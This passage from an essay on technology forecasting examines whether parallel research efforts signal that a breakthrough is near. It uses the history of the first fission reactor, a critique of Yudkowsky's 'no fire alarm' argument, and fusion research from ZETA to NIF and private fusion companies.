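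Rutherford was right about this method. In the same January 1936 lecture, he said slow neutrons would open up new possibilities if somebody could produce them in quantity with little energy. A reaction that made its own neutrons would meet that condition, so he came close to naming the missing prerequisite.

The moonshine remark bothered Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London. He realized that if an element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, those two could strike other nuclei and release four. Each reaction would set off the next in a chain reaction, and the experimenter would have to supply only the first neutron. Szilard began applying for patents on the chain reaction in 1934 and assigned the rights to the British Admiralty to keep the idea secret. But he didn't know which element would work. Beryllium, an early candidate, did not work, and neither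 did indium.

The Soviet theorist Lev Landau also said in 1934 that a neutron reaction that released further neutrons would solve the problem. John Dunning of Columbia University wrote in his notebook in January 1939 that he had been considering such a reaction since 1932–35, though by then he knew about fission. More than one person had therefore independently thought of a neutron chain reaction over four years before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. In the last days of 1938, Szilard asked the Admiralty to withdraw his patent because indium had failed, not knowing that the Berlin chemists had already made their discovery. A month later he cabled London asking that his request be ignored.

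### Fission without recognition

In Rome in 1934, Fermi's group bombarded one element after another with neutrons and found that slow neutrons were often more effective than fast ones. Uranium, the heaviest element then known, produced several new kinds of radioactivity, all of which involved nuclei giving off electrons. When a nucleus gives off an electron, it gains one unit of positive charge, which moves the atom one place up the periodic table. The neutrons therefore seemed to be turning uranium into heavier elements that do not occur in nature. Fermi thought it was too early to claim this, but the Italian press reported that he had done it.

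Otto Hahn, Lise Meitner and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin studied the radioactivity of bombarded uranium, as did Irène Joliot-Curie and Paul Savitch in Paris. Between 1935 and 1938 chemists tried to identify as many as sixteen sources of this radioactivity and attributed ten of them to new heavy elements, though nearly all of it came from fragments of uranium nuclei that had split.

Before fission was discovered, nobody had seen a nucleus lose a piece larger than an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). Badash and colleagues write that nobody seems to have speculated about splitting heavy elements before 1938, but at least one person had. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that uranium might be breaking into several large pieces, though neither she nor anyone else tested the idea.

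These years are hard to use as a test of the timing claim, because the number of teams depends on what counts as working on the problem. A forecaster would have found almost nobody except Szilard trying to start a chain reaction, and his patent was secret. At least three laboratories, in Rome, Berlin and Paris, were visibly bombarding uranium with neutrons, but a forecaster would have had no reason to connect their work with power. Nobody could have inferred from it that a reactor was only four to eight years away.

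Laboratories had the neutrons, uranium and good enough chemistry from 1934, but they lacked the right interpretation, much as Philipp Reis had lacked a clear idea of what the current in a telephone had to do. Expert opinion became, if anything, more pessimistic. In January 1936 Niels Bohr, the leading theorist of the nucleus, said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become".

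### How one result changed opinion

In December 1938 Hahn and Strassmann were trying to isolate what they took to be radium from uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. They used barium, which is chemically similar, to carry it out of the solution, but they couldn't separate the radioactivity from the barium. The supposed radium was itself barium, whose nucleus is little more than half as heavy as uranium's. At Christmas Meitner, who had escaped to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that absorbing a neutron makes the uranium nucleus stretch like a drop of liquid until it breaks in two. They calculated that each split released about 200 million electronvolts, whereas even the most energetic chemical reactions release only a few.

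When Frisch told Bohr that uranium nuclei could split, Bohr exclaimed that they had all been fools not to see it before. Frisch detected the energetic fragments in Copenhagen on 13 January 1939. Dunning's group at Columbia detected them on 25 January, without knowing of Frisch's experiment, and within days physicists in Washington, Baltimore, Berkeley and Paris had also confirmed fission. They could work quickly because they already had the equipment. Their results add little independent evidence, since most of the groups were responding to the same news.

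At Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer argued to a colleague that fission was impossible, saw its signals on an oscilloscope a few hours later, and was soon talking about power and bombs. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the laboratory, wrote to colleagues in early February that useful nuclear energy might not be so distant after all. A popular science magazine mentioned explosives on 11 February. In about six weeks, many physicists went from seeing atomic energy as a remote hope to seeing it as an open question they could settle by experiment.

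Physicists still disagreed about whether fission could lead to a chain reaction or a bomb. Frisch thought at first that the existence of uranium deposits showed that fission released too few neutrons for a chain reaction. When Szilard asked Fermi to keep his fission work secret, Fermi replied "Nuts!" In April Bohr told colleagues at Princeton that making a bomb would take the entire efforts of a country. He meant that nobody would do it, but the United States later spent about two billion dollars making one.

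### Why the number of neutrons mattered

Reed (2020), in *Piles of piles*, explains the physics behind the disagreement. Natural uranium is 99.3 percent uranium-238, which mostly captures neutrons without splitting, and 0.7 percent uranium-235, which splits easily. A slow neutron is over 200 times more likely to split a given uranium-235 nucleus than to be captured by a given uranium-238 nucleus, which is enough to make up for uranium-235 being outnumbered about 140 to one. But fission releases fast neutrons, so a reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Ordinary water absorbs too many. Graphite and heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen) work.

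A chain reaction keeps going if each neutron is replaced, on average, by at least one in the next generation. This average, *k*, is the product of three numbers:

*k* = *ν* × *a* × *b*

Here *ν* is the number of neutrons released per fission, *a* is the share of them that slow down and enter uranium, and *b* is the share of those that cause another fission. For a good graphite pile, as early reactors were called, modern values are about 0.80 for *a* and 0.54 for *b*. With these values, a chain reaction requires *ν* above about 2.3. The table shows what happens to one neutron over a hundred generations in a pile so large that hardly any neutrons escape.

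| Neutrons per fission | *k* | One neutron after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.86 | Practically none |
| 2.5 | 1.08 | About 2,200 |
| 3.5 | 1.51 | More than 10^17 |

Two groups measured *ν* in the spring of 1939. Frédéric Joliot, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski in Paris reported in March that fission released neutrons. Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues in New York had independently found the same by the middle of that month, and estimated about two per fission. On 22 April the Paris group published a figure of 3.5. The true figure is about 2.5. The New York estimate would have ruled out a graphite reactor, while the Paris figure would have made one look easy. Even an exact count would not have settled whether a chain reaction was possible, because nobody yet knew *a* or *b*, but the Paris figure persuaded many physicists that it was a real possibility.

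The neutron count was a clear case of near-simultaneous discovery, and the people involved overestimated how many rivals they had. Fermi wrote to Joliot in February that he thought every nuclear physics laboratory was studying fission. *Scientists with a secret* (Spencer Weart, 1976) found that the French also believed scientists everywhere were working on the neutron question, when only Paris and New York were doing this kind of experiment. An outside observer would have had little chance of counting the teams correctly, since even Fermi and Joliot misjudged the number in their own field.

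The April paper quickly brought in more teams. George Thomson in Britain warned his government and began experiments. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote separately to the War Office about explosives. Weart thinks the paper may also have prompted Soviet physicists to approach their Academy of Sciences. This sudden rise in the number of teams added little to what the paper itself had shown, because they were all reacting to one measurement, which was too high. A forecaster who took the rise as a sign that a reactor was near would still have been right.

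### From Birmingham to Chicago

In 1939 most physicists imagined an atomic bomb made of many tons of natural uranium, which they correctly thought impractical. In the spring of 1940 Frisch, who had moved to Birmingham, and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a few kilograms of pure uranium-235 would be enough. Their figure was too low, since a bare sphere needs about fifty kilograms, but an aircraft could carry that too. The Frisch–Peierls memorandum revived a British programme that was close to being abandoned. In the summer of 1941 the British passed their conclusions to Washington, where they gave new urgency to a slow American effort.

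The reactor became urgent because it could produce plutonium, which offered a second route to a bomb. Uranium-238 that captures a neutron turns into plutonium within days, and physicists at Berkeley had shown by July 1941 that plutonium splits as uranium-235 does. Chemists can also separate plutonium from uranium much more easily than anyone can separate uranium-235 from uranium-238.

Some forecasts from late 1941 were very accurate. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences estimated in November that an all-out effort might produce bombs in three or four years, and the first fell on Hiroshima in August 1945. The physicist Arthur Compton, who had taken charge of reactor work, wrote on 20 December that he aimed to have a chain reaction by 1 October 1942. He achieved it on 2 December, about two months late.

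Compton could be so precise partly because Fermi's team could measure how close they were. They built dozens of small piles of graphite and uranium that could not sustain a reaction, and measured how quickly neutrons from a source died away inside them. From that they calculated *k* for a very large pile of the same materials. It was 0.87 in the autumn of 1941 and passed one in the summer of 1942 as purer graphite and uranium arrived. After that, they mainly needed enough of both to build a pile from which few neutrons would escape.

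### Secrecy as a test of independence

The war cut the national groups off from one another, so their later work is a rough natural experiment in independent invention. The groups still shared a base of published results. Szilard had tried to organize a secrecy pact in early 1939, but Joliot's team declined to join. By the end of that year, anyone who read the journals knew that neutrons split uranium, that each fission released two or three more neutrons, and that uranium-235 was the isotope that slow neutrons split.

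Scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939. American physicists followed in mid-1940, after Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to submit papers on uranium to a committee before printing them. Weart reports that Szilard, the Paris group, Werner Heisenberg in Germany and several Soviet groups nevertheless all concluded between June 1939 and February 1940 that a reactor would work if somebody found a suitable moderator.

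Weart (1977), in *Secrecy, simultaneous discovery, and the theory of nuclear reactors*, examined one piece of theory in detail. The four-factor formula gives *k* for a pile so large that no neutrons escape:

*k* = *η* × *ε* × *p* × *f*

Fission releases an average of *η* new neutrons for every slow neutron that uranium absorbs. The factor *ε* raises this number slightly to account for fissions that fast neutrons cause. A neutron has probability *p* of slowing down without being captured by uranium-238. Uranium absorbs a fraction *f* of the slow neutrons, and the moderator and impurities absorb the rest. Round values for a good graphite pile are 1.35, 1.03, 0.88 and 0.88, which again make *k* about 1.08.

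Physicists in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States derived this formula independently at least six times. The repetition is not very surprising, because anyone who follows a neutron from one fission to the next and multiplies the chances at each stage will arrive at something like it. The groups differed much more in how they used the formula. Most ignored it, and only the French and Fermi's Chicago team combined it with experiments, in entirely different ways. Weart concludes that simultaneous discovery does not show that the physics had to develop in one particular way.

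The groups also chose different moderators. In early 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that graphite absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard wanted to keep the result secret, which made Fermi lose his temper, and George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, asked Fermi not to publish. In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. Historians usually attribute his error to impurities in the graphite. The formula shows that a small amount of impurity is enough to make graphite unusable. If *f* falls from 0.88 to 0.80, *k* falls from 1.08 to 0.98, and a pile of that graphite cannot sustain a chain reaction at any size.

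The Germans turned to heavy water and never got enough of it. The French had tested graphite but also settled on heavy water, and Soviet physicists at first did not seriously consider graphite. Weart suggests that all of these groups might have chosen differently if they had seen the American measurement. Sharing it might have brought several reactors closer to completion, so the groups' isolation made their work more independent but probably also slower.

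Germany never built a working reactor, though Reed counts about 20 German piles among the roughly 90 built in six countries by the end of 1946. About 60 were American. His count treats rebuilt piles as separate and includes test columns that held no uranium. When war broke out, the German army already had an office for fission research, while the American government had barely begun to pay attention to the subject. But the army cut its support in the winter of 1941–42 as the war in Russia went badly, two groups worked separately on piles, and Allied bombing forced both to move. The last German pile, in a cave at Haigerloch, still could not sustain a chain reaction when American troops captured it in April 1945. The Soviet Union started its first reactor in 1946, and Reed says the design came from an American reactor through espionage.

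Wartime secrecy separated the western Allies, Germany and the Soviet Union, and only the western Allies had a reactor when the war ended. A forecaster in 1940 who expected a reactor soon because several countries were working on one would have been right about the date, but mainly because of the American effort. If the Americans had given uranium as low a priority as the Germans did in 1942, the first reactor might have come years later, even though just as many countries were working on one in 1940.

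Secrecy also hid the evidence a forecaster would have wanted. Physicists published nearly a hundred papers on fission in the year after its discovery, but from mid-1940 American papers on the subject largely disappeared, even as more people joined the work. Counting publications would have suggested that interest was fading. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov drew the right conclusion, and in 1942 he wrote to Stalin that the missing papers meant the Americans were working on a bomb.

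### Fermi's doubts and the fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) generalizes from Fermi to argue that no event will make it clear to everyone at once that AI with broadly human abilities is close. A fire alarm works because it makes leaving the building socially acceptable, whereas people can always argue about whether smoke under a door means there is a fire.

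He claims that major technologies often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to some of the people building them. His main evidence, besides Wilbur Wright's fifty-year forecast, is that Fermi in 1939 was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. He also believes Fermi said a year later that net power from fission, if possible at all, was fifty years off, but admits he has lost the citation.

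Yudkowsky thinks people say "decades" when they cannot see how to do something, and that being unable to see how feels much the same two years before a success as fifty years before it. He also argues that progress depends on the best-informed people in a field, so an average expert's doubts are weak evidence, and that experts judge difficulty by their present tools. He gives Rutherford's 1933 dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine" as an example, though he describes it as a remark about fission, which nobody had discovered yet.

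The evidence about Fermi is weaker than it first appears. The 90 percent figure seems to come from Szilard's memory of a conversation in early 1939. Fermi had called a chain reaction a remote possibility, and when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, he said ten percent. Nobody had yet measured whether fission released neutrons. Fermi helped measure this within weeks, and on 17 March he explained the possible uses of a chain reaction to naval officers in Washington. He had given a probability, not a date, and events with a ten percent chance do sometimes happen. Even so, he spent that summer studying cosmic rays, so he cannot have thought a reactor was urgent.

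A larger problem is that Yudkowsky picked two people who expressed doubt shortly before they succeeded. To show that expert doubt carries no information, he would also need to know how often experts were just as doubtful about things that were far off, such as controlled fusion. He concedes that people who said powered flight was decades away were once right, but he doesn't count them. The table gives a wider range of views on atomic energy, taken from Badash and colleagues.

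| Date | Forecaster | View of releasing atomic energy | Years to the Chicago reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | Frederick Soddy, chemist | The Earth may be a store of explosives awaiting a detonator | 39 |
| 1922 | Vladimir Vernadsky, mineralogist | Inevitable, perhaps soon, perhaps after a century | 20 |
| 1924 | J. B. S. Haldane, biochemist | Will come, but after travel to the Moon | 18 |
| 1933 | Rutherford | Moonshine with present means | 9 |
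| 1934 | Albert Einstein | Attempts are fruitless | 8 |
| 1935 | Joliot | Scientists will learn to cause explosive chain reactions | 7 |
| 1936 | Bohr | Seems more remote as knowledge grows | 7 |
| January 1939 | H. C. Dickinson, US Bureau of Standards | Possible, but unattainable in practice | 4 |

These are quotable remarks, mostly by famous people, so they can't show how common each view was. But Yudkowsky could have chosen Joliot and drawn the opposite lesson, and the remarks show no steady rise in confidence as 1942 approached. If a sceptic had said every January from 1903 to 1942 that nobody would achieve a chain reaction within ten years, they would have been right the first thirty times and wrong the last ten. Nothing in that record would have warned anyone in 1933, which supports Yudkowsky's view that a history of correct doubt is a poor guide to when the doubt will fail.

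But opinion did change once there was something to measure, and Yudkowsky goes too far when he says that people can rarely forecast such developments confidently more than a year or two ahead. The National Academy committee correctly forecast almost four years ahead. Its members had seen the secret American results, and Compton had learned that the British had reported on bombs. This fits Yudkowsky's point that outsiders cannot see what the leading project knows. A physicist outside the project who read the journals had less to go on in 1942 than in 1939.

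## Fusion power, the 1950s to 2026

Physicists had a working fission reactor four years after they discovered fission. Fusion, which joins light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones, has taken much longer. Experimenters first produced fusion reactions in 1934 with a particle accelerator, and by the early 1950s British, American and Soviet teams were trying to get power from them. In December 2022 a laser facility in California became the first to release more energy from controlled fusion than it delivered to the target. Nobody has built a fusion power station, although capable teams in several countries have repeatedly seemed close.

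### What a reactor has to achieve

The easiest fusion reaction to start joins deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, to produce a helium nucleus and a neutron that together carry 17.6 million electronvolts of energy. The neutron takes about four-fifths of that energy and escapes, while the helium nucleus can stay in the fuel and heat it. Nuclei repel one another, so they fuse in useful numbers only at around 100 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of separate nuclei and electrons, and it must not touch the walls of its container. Magnetic confinement holds a thin plasma in place with magnetic fields. Inertial confinement crushes a tiny fuel capsule, usually with lasers, so quickly that the fuel fuses before it flies apart.

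Suppose a plasma has density *n*, temperature *T* and confinement time *τ*, which is roughly how long it holds its heat. Helium nuclei heat each cubic metre at a rate of *n*²⟨*σv*⟩*E*/4, where ⟨*σv*⟩ measures how readily the nuclei react at that temperature and *E* is the energy of one helium nucleus. The plasma contains 3*nT* of heat and loses it at a rate of 3*nT*/*τ*. It can therefore keep itself hot when

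*n* × *T* × *τ* > 12*T*² / (⟨*σv*⟩*E*)

The left side is the triple product. Physicists usually give the temperature in thousands of electronvolts (keV), and 1 keV corresponds to about 11.6 million degrees. The right side is lowest near 15 keV, where it is about 3 × 10^21 keV seconds per cubic metre.

*Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) compiles these quantities for machines from the whole history of the field. Its update, *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025), warns that a longer confinement time can make up for a lower density, but nothing can make up for a low temperature. For instance, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories reached a triple product above 10^21, about the level at which a magnetic machine at 20 keV would break even. But its plasma was only at 2.6 keV, so it was much further from breaking even than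 its triple product suggests.

Claims about "net energy" can refer to two different ratios. Scientific gain, *Q*, is the fusion energy divided by the energy delivered to the fuel. Engineering gain is the electricity a plant produces divided by the electricity it uses. If the heating system has efficiency *h* and the plant turns heat into electricity with efficiency *e*, then, ignoring pumps and other equipment,

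engineering gain = *h* × *e* × (*Q* + 1)

With heating that is 50 percent efficient and turbines that are 40 percent efficient, a plant needs a *Q* of 4 just to power itself, and about 19 to sell three-quarters of its electricity. If the heating comes from lasers that are 10 percent efficient, those figures rise to 24 and 99. A commercial plant must also run reliably for years, make its own tritium from lithium, withstand constant neutron bombardment and sell power at a price buyers will pay.

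### ZETA and the neutrons of 1958

In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that someone would find a way to control fusion within two decades. Several laboratories were already working on the pinch, in which a strong current through the plasma creates a magnetic field that squeezes it. But the plasma kept buckling and breaking up. Britain built ZETA, a ring-shaped pinch machine at Harwell with extra magnets to steady the plasma. It was the largest fusion machine in the world when it started in August 1957.

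On 30 August ZETA began producing about a million neutrons per pulse. Its light suggested a temperature of one to five million degrees, at which fusion would produce roughly as many neutrons as the team was seeing. Smaller American pinch machines at Los Alamos also gave off neutrons. *Nature* published the British and American results together on 25 January 1958. John Cockcroft, who ran Harwell, told reporters he was "90 percent certain" the neutrons came from fusion, and the newspapers reported it as fact.

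The teams were using the same kind of machine and making the same mistake, which was to treat neutrons as evidence of a hot plasma. Their results therefore did not confirm one another, though an observer could reasonably have thought they did. When a pinch becomes unstable, it creates strong electric fields that drive some nuclei into others, which releases neutrons even though the plasma as a whole is cool. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet nuclear programme, had described this source of error in a lecture at Harwell in 1956. In early 1958 three American physicists estimated temperatures from how well the plasmas conducted electricity, and got about a tenth of the values inferred from the neutrons.

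Basil Rose showed that ZETA's neutrons did not come from thermonuclear fusion by measuring which way they were moving. A hot plasma should emit neutrons evenly in all directions, but ZETA's had a preferred direction, which reversed when he reversed the current. Cockcroft published a retraction on 16 May. Around the same time, groups in Osaka, Uppsala and Leningrad were announcing or building their own pinch machines, so the number of teams was rising just as the result that had attracted many of them was withdrawn.

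Even if the first measurements had been right, ZETA's plasma would have been only about a twentieth as hot as a reactor needs. In February 1959 the British cancelled a larger successor meant to produce net power. The first scientific gain above one came 64 years after the January 1958 announcement.

### Tokamaks after 1968

Through most of the 1960s, plasmas leaked out of magnetic machines faster than theory could explain, and many researchers became pessimistic. At a 1968 meeting in Novosibirsk, Soviet physicists presented results from a tokamak called T-3. Like ZETA, a tokamak drives a current around a ring of plasma, but external magnets supply most of its field. T-3's electrons had reached about 1 keV, a hundred times the figure for ZETA.

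After ZETA, other physicists were wary. The American Lyman Spitzer openly doubted the Soviet temperature figures, so the team's leader, Lev Artsimovich, invited a British group to bring its own instruments to Moscow. Using a method developed on ZETA, the group shone a laser into the plasma and worked out the temperature from the scattered light. Its November 1969 paper confirmed the figures, and laboratories around the world rushed to build tokamaks.

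This rush was a much better sign than the one in 1958, because the teams were responding to a result that a rival country had checked by a different method. But it didn't show that a reactor was near. Dozens of groups had chosen the same design for the same reason, so the number of groups was little indication of how much more development the design needed.

The triple product was a better measure of the remaining distance. T-3's was well over ten thousand times too low for a reactor. The record then doubled about every two years, and by the mid-1990s the best tokamaks had closed most of that gap. The American machine TFTR set the tokamak record in 1996, and the European machine JET reached the highest tokamak gain, about two-thirds, in 1997. Wurzel and Hsu found that both records still stood in 2025.

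A forecaster who extended the trend in 1996 would also have been disappointed. TFTR was within about a factor of ten of the self-heating threshold, so another six or seven years at the old pace would have brought ignition by about 2003. That pace had depended on building larger machines each generation, and no government built the next one in time. JET later produced more energy per pulse, including 69 megajoules in 2023 at a gain of 0.37, but its operators designed those runs to last longer and to prepare for a successor rather than to set a gain record.

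### The American plan of 1976

After the 1973 oil crisis, the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) drew up a detailed schedule for developing fusion power. Its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) sets out five levels of effort, called "Logics", and gives the date at which each might lead to a demonstration reactor.

| Path | How the programme would spend | Demonstration reactor |
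|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never |
| Logic II | Growing budgets, but new projects wait for money | Early 21st century |
| Logic III | Ample but limited funds | 1998 |
| Logic IV | Money only a secondary limit | Early to mid-1990s |
| Logic V | Every reasonable request met at once | Around 1990 |

The whole effort would cost about $15 billion in 1978 dollars. The planners said the dates also depended on results in physics and engineering, and that assuming good or bad luck could shift them substantially. Their 1998 date for a reactor was more an estimate of what a certain amount of money would buy than a forecast.

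An observer in 1976 could have found plenty of parallel effort. ERDA counted the American programme as only a third of the world total, and Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union were building or planning large tokamaks of their own. Counting countries overstates how independent these programmes were, since the governments exchanged staff and results and tried to make their machines complement one another. Coordination may have been a sensible way to spend the money, but it meant every programme shared the risk that the tokamak was a poor choice.

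In 1980 Congress passed an act, now in the U.S. Code, which states that progress in fusion was limited by funds "rather than technical barriers". The act set goals of an engineering device by 1990 and a demonstration plant around 2000. A year earlier GAO, the congressional auditor, had reached nearly the opposite view. It described fusion as still in basic research, with formidable problems in physics and engineering, and thought it premature to assume that anyone had identified all of them.

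The programme did not get the money. The U.S. Department of Energy (1985) explained that energy and economic circumstances had changed since the programme adopted its goal of a reactor by 2000. The Energy Research Advisory Board (1986) noted that the department's new plan did not explicitly extend to a demonstration plant, and warned against committing too early to the tokamak. By 1990 American planners were aiming for a demonstration plant in 2020, provided that budgets rose, but that date also passed without one.

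### Harder physics or less money

Supporters of fusion often blame the delay on a lack of funding, and they have a good case for the years after 1976. By 1990 the United States had spent about $11 billion on fusion since the programme began. In the same dollars, the 1976 estimate for reaching a demonstration reactor was about $36 billion. The reference plan called for four major new tokamaks, each building on the last, but the United States built only TFTR. The forecast of 1998 can't be counted as a failure, because its main condition was never met.

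More money might not have produced a reactor in 1998. TFTR, the first machine in the sequence, was built with scientific breakeven (a gain of 1) as a goal, but its gain reached only about 0.27. JET came closer but also fell short. After TFTR missed its target by almost a factor of four, the designers of the next machine would probably have needed more time, more money or both. Other governments were free to spend when Congress would not, but none built a demonstration plant either. Their joint successor to JET, the ITER tokamak in France, has had long delays despite funding from many countries. In 2024 its managers postponed operation with deuterium and tritium until 2039.

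A shortage of money explains even less of the delay in the first two decades, most of which came from the physics. Between 1958 and 1968 the main problem was that plasmas became unstable and lost heat in ways nobody understood, and building a larger ZETA would not have fixed that. After about 1980, the shortage of money made hard physics problems slower to solve. Slow progress also weakened political support for funding, because politicians lose interest when a technology remains distant, and cheap oil in the 1980s made it easier for them to wait.

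A forecaster in 1976 therefore had to predict funding as well as how the plasma would behave. The number of teams working on fusion helped little with either prediction, because many laboratories can stay busy for decades on budgets too small to build the next machine.

### Whether control was the missing piece

Kokotajlo thought fusion might count against his argument about airplane engines. He told one reader that experimenters had matched the Sun's temperature and pressure for some time, so control of the plasma must have been the key variable they lacked. The reader replied that a reactor has to do far better than the Sun, because a small piece of the Sun releases very little energy. (Its core gives off less than 300 watts per cubic metre.) On this view, temperature and pressure largely determine progress, and control is a secondary problem, as wing shape was for airplanes. He added that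 extra temperature and pressure can make up for poor control, as they do in a hydrogen bomb. Kokotajlo deferred to him and concluded that fusion might not be a counterexample.

If a plasma's pressure stays at a fixed fraction of the magnetic pressure, its fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field. ITER's design field is 5.3 tesla. Newer superconductors make a field of 12.2 tesla possible, which would give about 28 times as much power from the same volume.

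But control is hard to treat as secondary, because the triple product is essentially pressure multiplied by confinement time, and poor control shortens that time. Wurzel and Hsu describe experiments in which the Canadian company General Fusion used explosives to compress a plasma, raising its electron density almost 200-fold. The compression took 139 microseconds, but the electrons lost their heat in about 50, so they got no hotter, and the nuclei warmed only from 600 to 629 electronvolts. Fusion is therefore a mixed case for Kokotajlo's argument, since a stronger field widens the range of workable designs, but researchers spent decades learning how to keep the heat in.

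### Ignition in California

The first machine to pass a scientific gain of one was the National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which uses lasers and is not a tokamak. It fires 192 beams into a small metal cylinder, producing X-rays that crush a fuel capsule inside. NIF's main purpose is to help maintain American nuclear weapons without test explosions. AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026) notes that a gain above one had been the goal since 2009. The laboratory had originally planned to reach it by 2012 but took ten years longer, even though the $3.5 billion machine was finished and running.

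Physics World's *National Ignition Facility demonstrates net fusion energy gain in world first* reported that a shot on 5 December 2022 released 3.15 megajoules. The lasers had delivered 2.05 megajoules, so the gain was about 1.5. The yield rose to 5.2 megajoules in February 2024. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), a shot on 7 April 2025 produced 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser energy, a gain of 4.13. An earlier test of the same target design produced only 5 megajoules, and the laboratory attributes the increase to a better-made target and better laser delivery.

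The record was still 8.6 megajoules in late 2026, according to the Russian-language report *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026). The report attributes the improvement over older designs to the tungsten in the capsule's shell. The concentration of tungsten now rises and falls gradually instead of abruptly, which seems to keep shell material from mixing into the fuel.

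The lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, and even the record shot returned less than 3 percent of that, as heat rather than electricity. A power plant would also need about 5 to 20 shots a second, according to OKDIARIO's *California fires the world’s largest energy laser at a target*, whereas NIF had achieved ignition ten times in total by October 2025. In February 2026, NIF's director reported that damage to the optics had forced a temporary limit on laser energy (Brunton 2026, *National Ignition Facility Update*).

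### The private companies

Most of the visible parallel effort is now in private companies. The Nuclear Industry Association's *Fusion industry attracts record annual funding of $4.48bn* (2026) reports the results of an annual industry survey that covered 23 companies in 2021 and 56 in 2026. The 56 companies raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026, bringing the total to $14.24 billion. The count depends on which companies are included. The American Nuclear Society's *Funding growth for private fusion companies* (2025) cites a different report that found 77, and the industry survey probably misses several in China.

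In 2021, more than two-thirds of the fusion companies surveyed expected fusion electricity on the grid in the 2030s. In 2026, 71 percent expected commercial power by the 2030s, according to Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026). The expected date did not slip to a later decade in those five years, as fusion forecasts usually have. But these forecasts come from companies that need investors, and most have far too little money to test them. Tomorrow's World Today's *Nuclear Fusion Industry Raises Nearly $4.5 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the companies need an average of $2.7 billion to build a working plant. The average company in the survey has raised about a tenth of that.

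Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the best funded with $4 billion, is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. The company has shown that its high-field superconducting magnets work, and has tested 13 of the large coils. Shankland (2026), writing for the company in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, says SPARC is designed for a gain above 10, which leaves some margin for reaching a gain of one. The company has not yet tested that claim with a plasma. It once expected to run SPARC in 2025, but its chief scientist now says 2027, with a power plant on the grid in the early 2030s, according to Khaleej Times' *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan’s Fujikura* (2026).

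Helion Energy has promised electricity to Microsoft by 2028. Antena 3's *Miliarde de dolari pentru a prinde „Soarele într-o sticlă”*, relaying a *Financial Times* investigation, contrasts that promise with the prediction of ITER's chief scientist, Alain Bécoulet, that no fusion plant will connect to the grid in the next five to ten years. He works for a slower rival project, so he isn't neutral either. No fusion experiment has yet produced more electricity than it used.

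Companies have published some results in peer-reviewed journals. The table uses the figures that Wurzel and Hsu collected. It compares each triple product with 10^21 keV seconds per cubic metre, which is roughly what a magnetic machine at 20 keV needs for a scientific gain of one.

| Company and machine | Temperature | Triple product | Share of 10^21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokamak Energy, ST40 | 9.6 keV | 6.3 × 10^18 | 0.6% |
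| Zap Energy, FuZE | 2.4 keV (electrons) | 1.2 × 10^18, with an assumed confinement time | 0.1% |
| General Fusion, PCS | 0.63 keV | 3.8 × 10^16 | 0.004% |
| TAE Technologies, C-2W | 1 keV (electrons) | About 3 × 10^16 | 0.003% |

The published results are about 160 to 40,000 times too low for breakeven, though these machines were not built to reach it and companies may have better results that they haven't published. Some announcements use a more flattering measure. *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company* (Proctor, 2026) reports that Fuse Energy Technologies claimed in August 2026 to have set the record for neutrons from a private company, with 1.27 × 10^12 in one shot. If every neutron came from deuterium-tritium fusion, the shot released about 3.6 joules. NIF's record shot released more than two million times as much.

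The companies are also less independent than one might expect from their number. Inertia Enterprises (2026), which raised $450 million to build a laser fusion plant, has licensed nearly 200 Livermore patents and is paying the laboratory's scientists to help design its targets. Its prospects depend heavily on the same physics as NIF's.

Stronger magnets make smaller tokamaks more plausible, which is a good technical reason for part of the growth since 2018. But in Cyprus Mail's *Global fusion energy investments hit record $4.48 billion* (2026), the head of the industry association attributed the surge in investment mainly to demand for electricity, including from data centres. That demand is not evidence that fusion is near.

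### What the count of teams missed

If "near" means that a scientific gain above one is at most ten years away, fusion became near in December 2012. British and American teams were both running pinch machines by 1952, so there was parallel effort for about sixty years while fusion was still far off, and it continued once fusion was near. The likelihood ratio for parallel effort within this case is therefore about one. Those sixty years don't count as sixty separate cases, because the same laboratories and ideas run through them, but they are evidence against treating a crowded field as a sign of imminent success.

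The number of teams was also a poor guide to which approach would first reach a gain above one. Most teams in magnetic fusion were working on tokamaks, but a weapons laboratory got there first, with a laser that had no close competitor. The triple product would have been more useful than the number of teams at almost every stage. By that measure, tokamaks in 1970 had made a real advance but were still short by a factor of more than ten thousand, and in the 2000s progress had stalled while thousands of researchers remained at work. The triple product can't be used to predict when a power station will be built, because it leaves out tritium supply, materials, reliability and cost. After ignition it stops being useful even for laser experiments, because in NIF's best shots the burning fuel blows itself apart sooner and the triple product falls.

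## Driverless cars, 2009 to 2026

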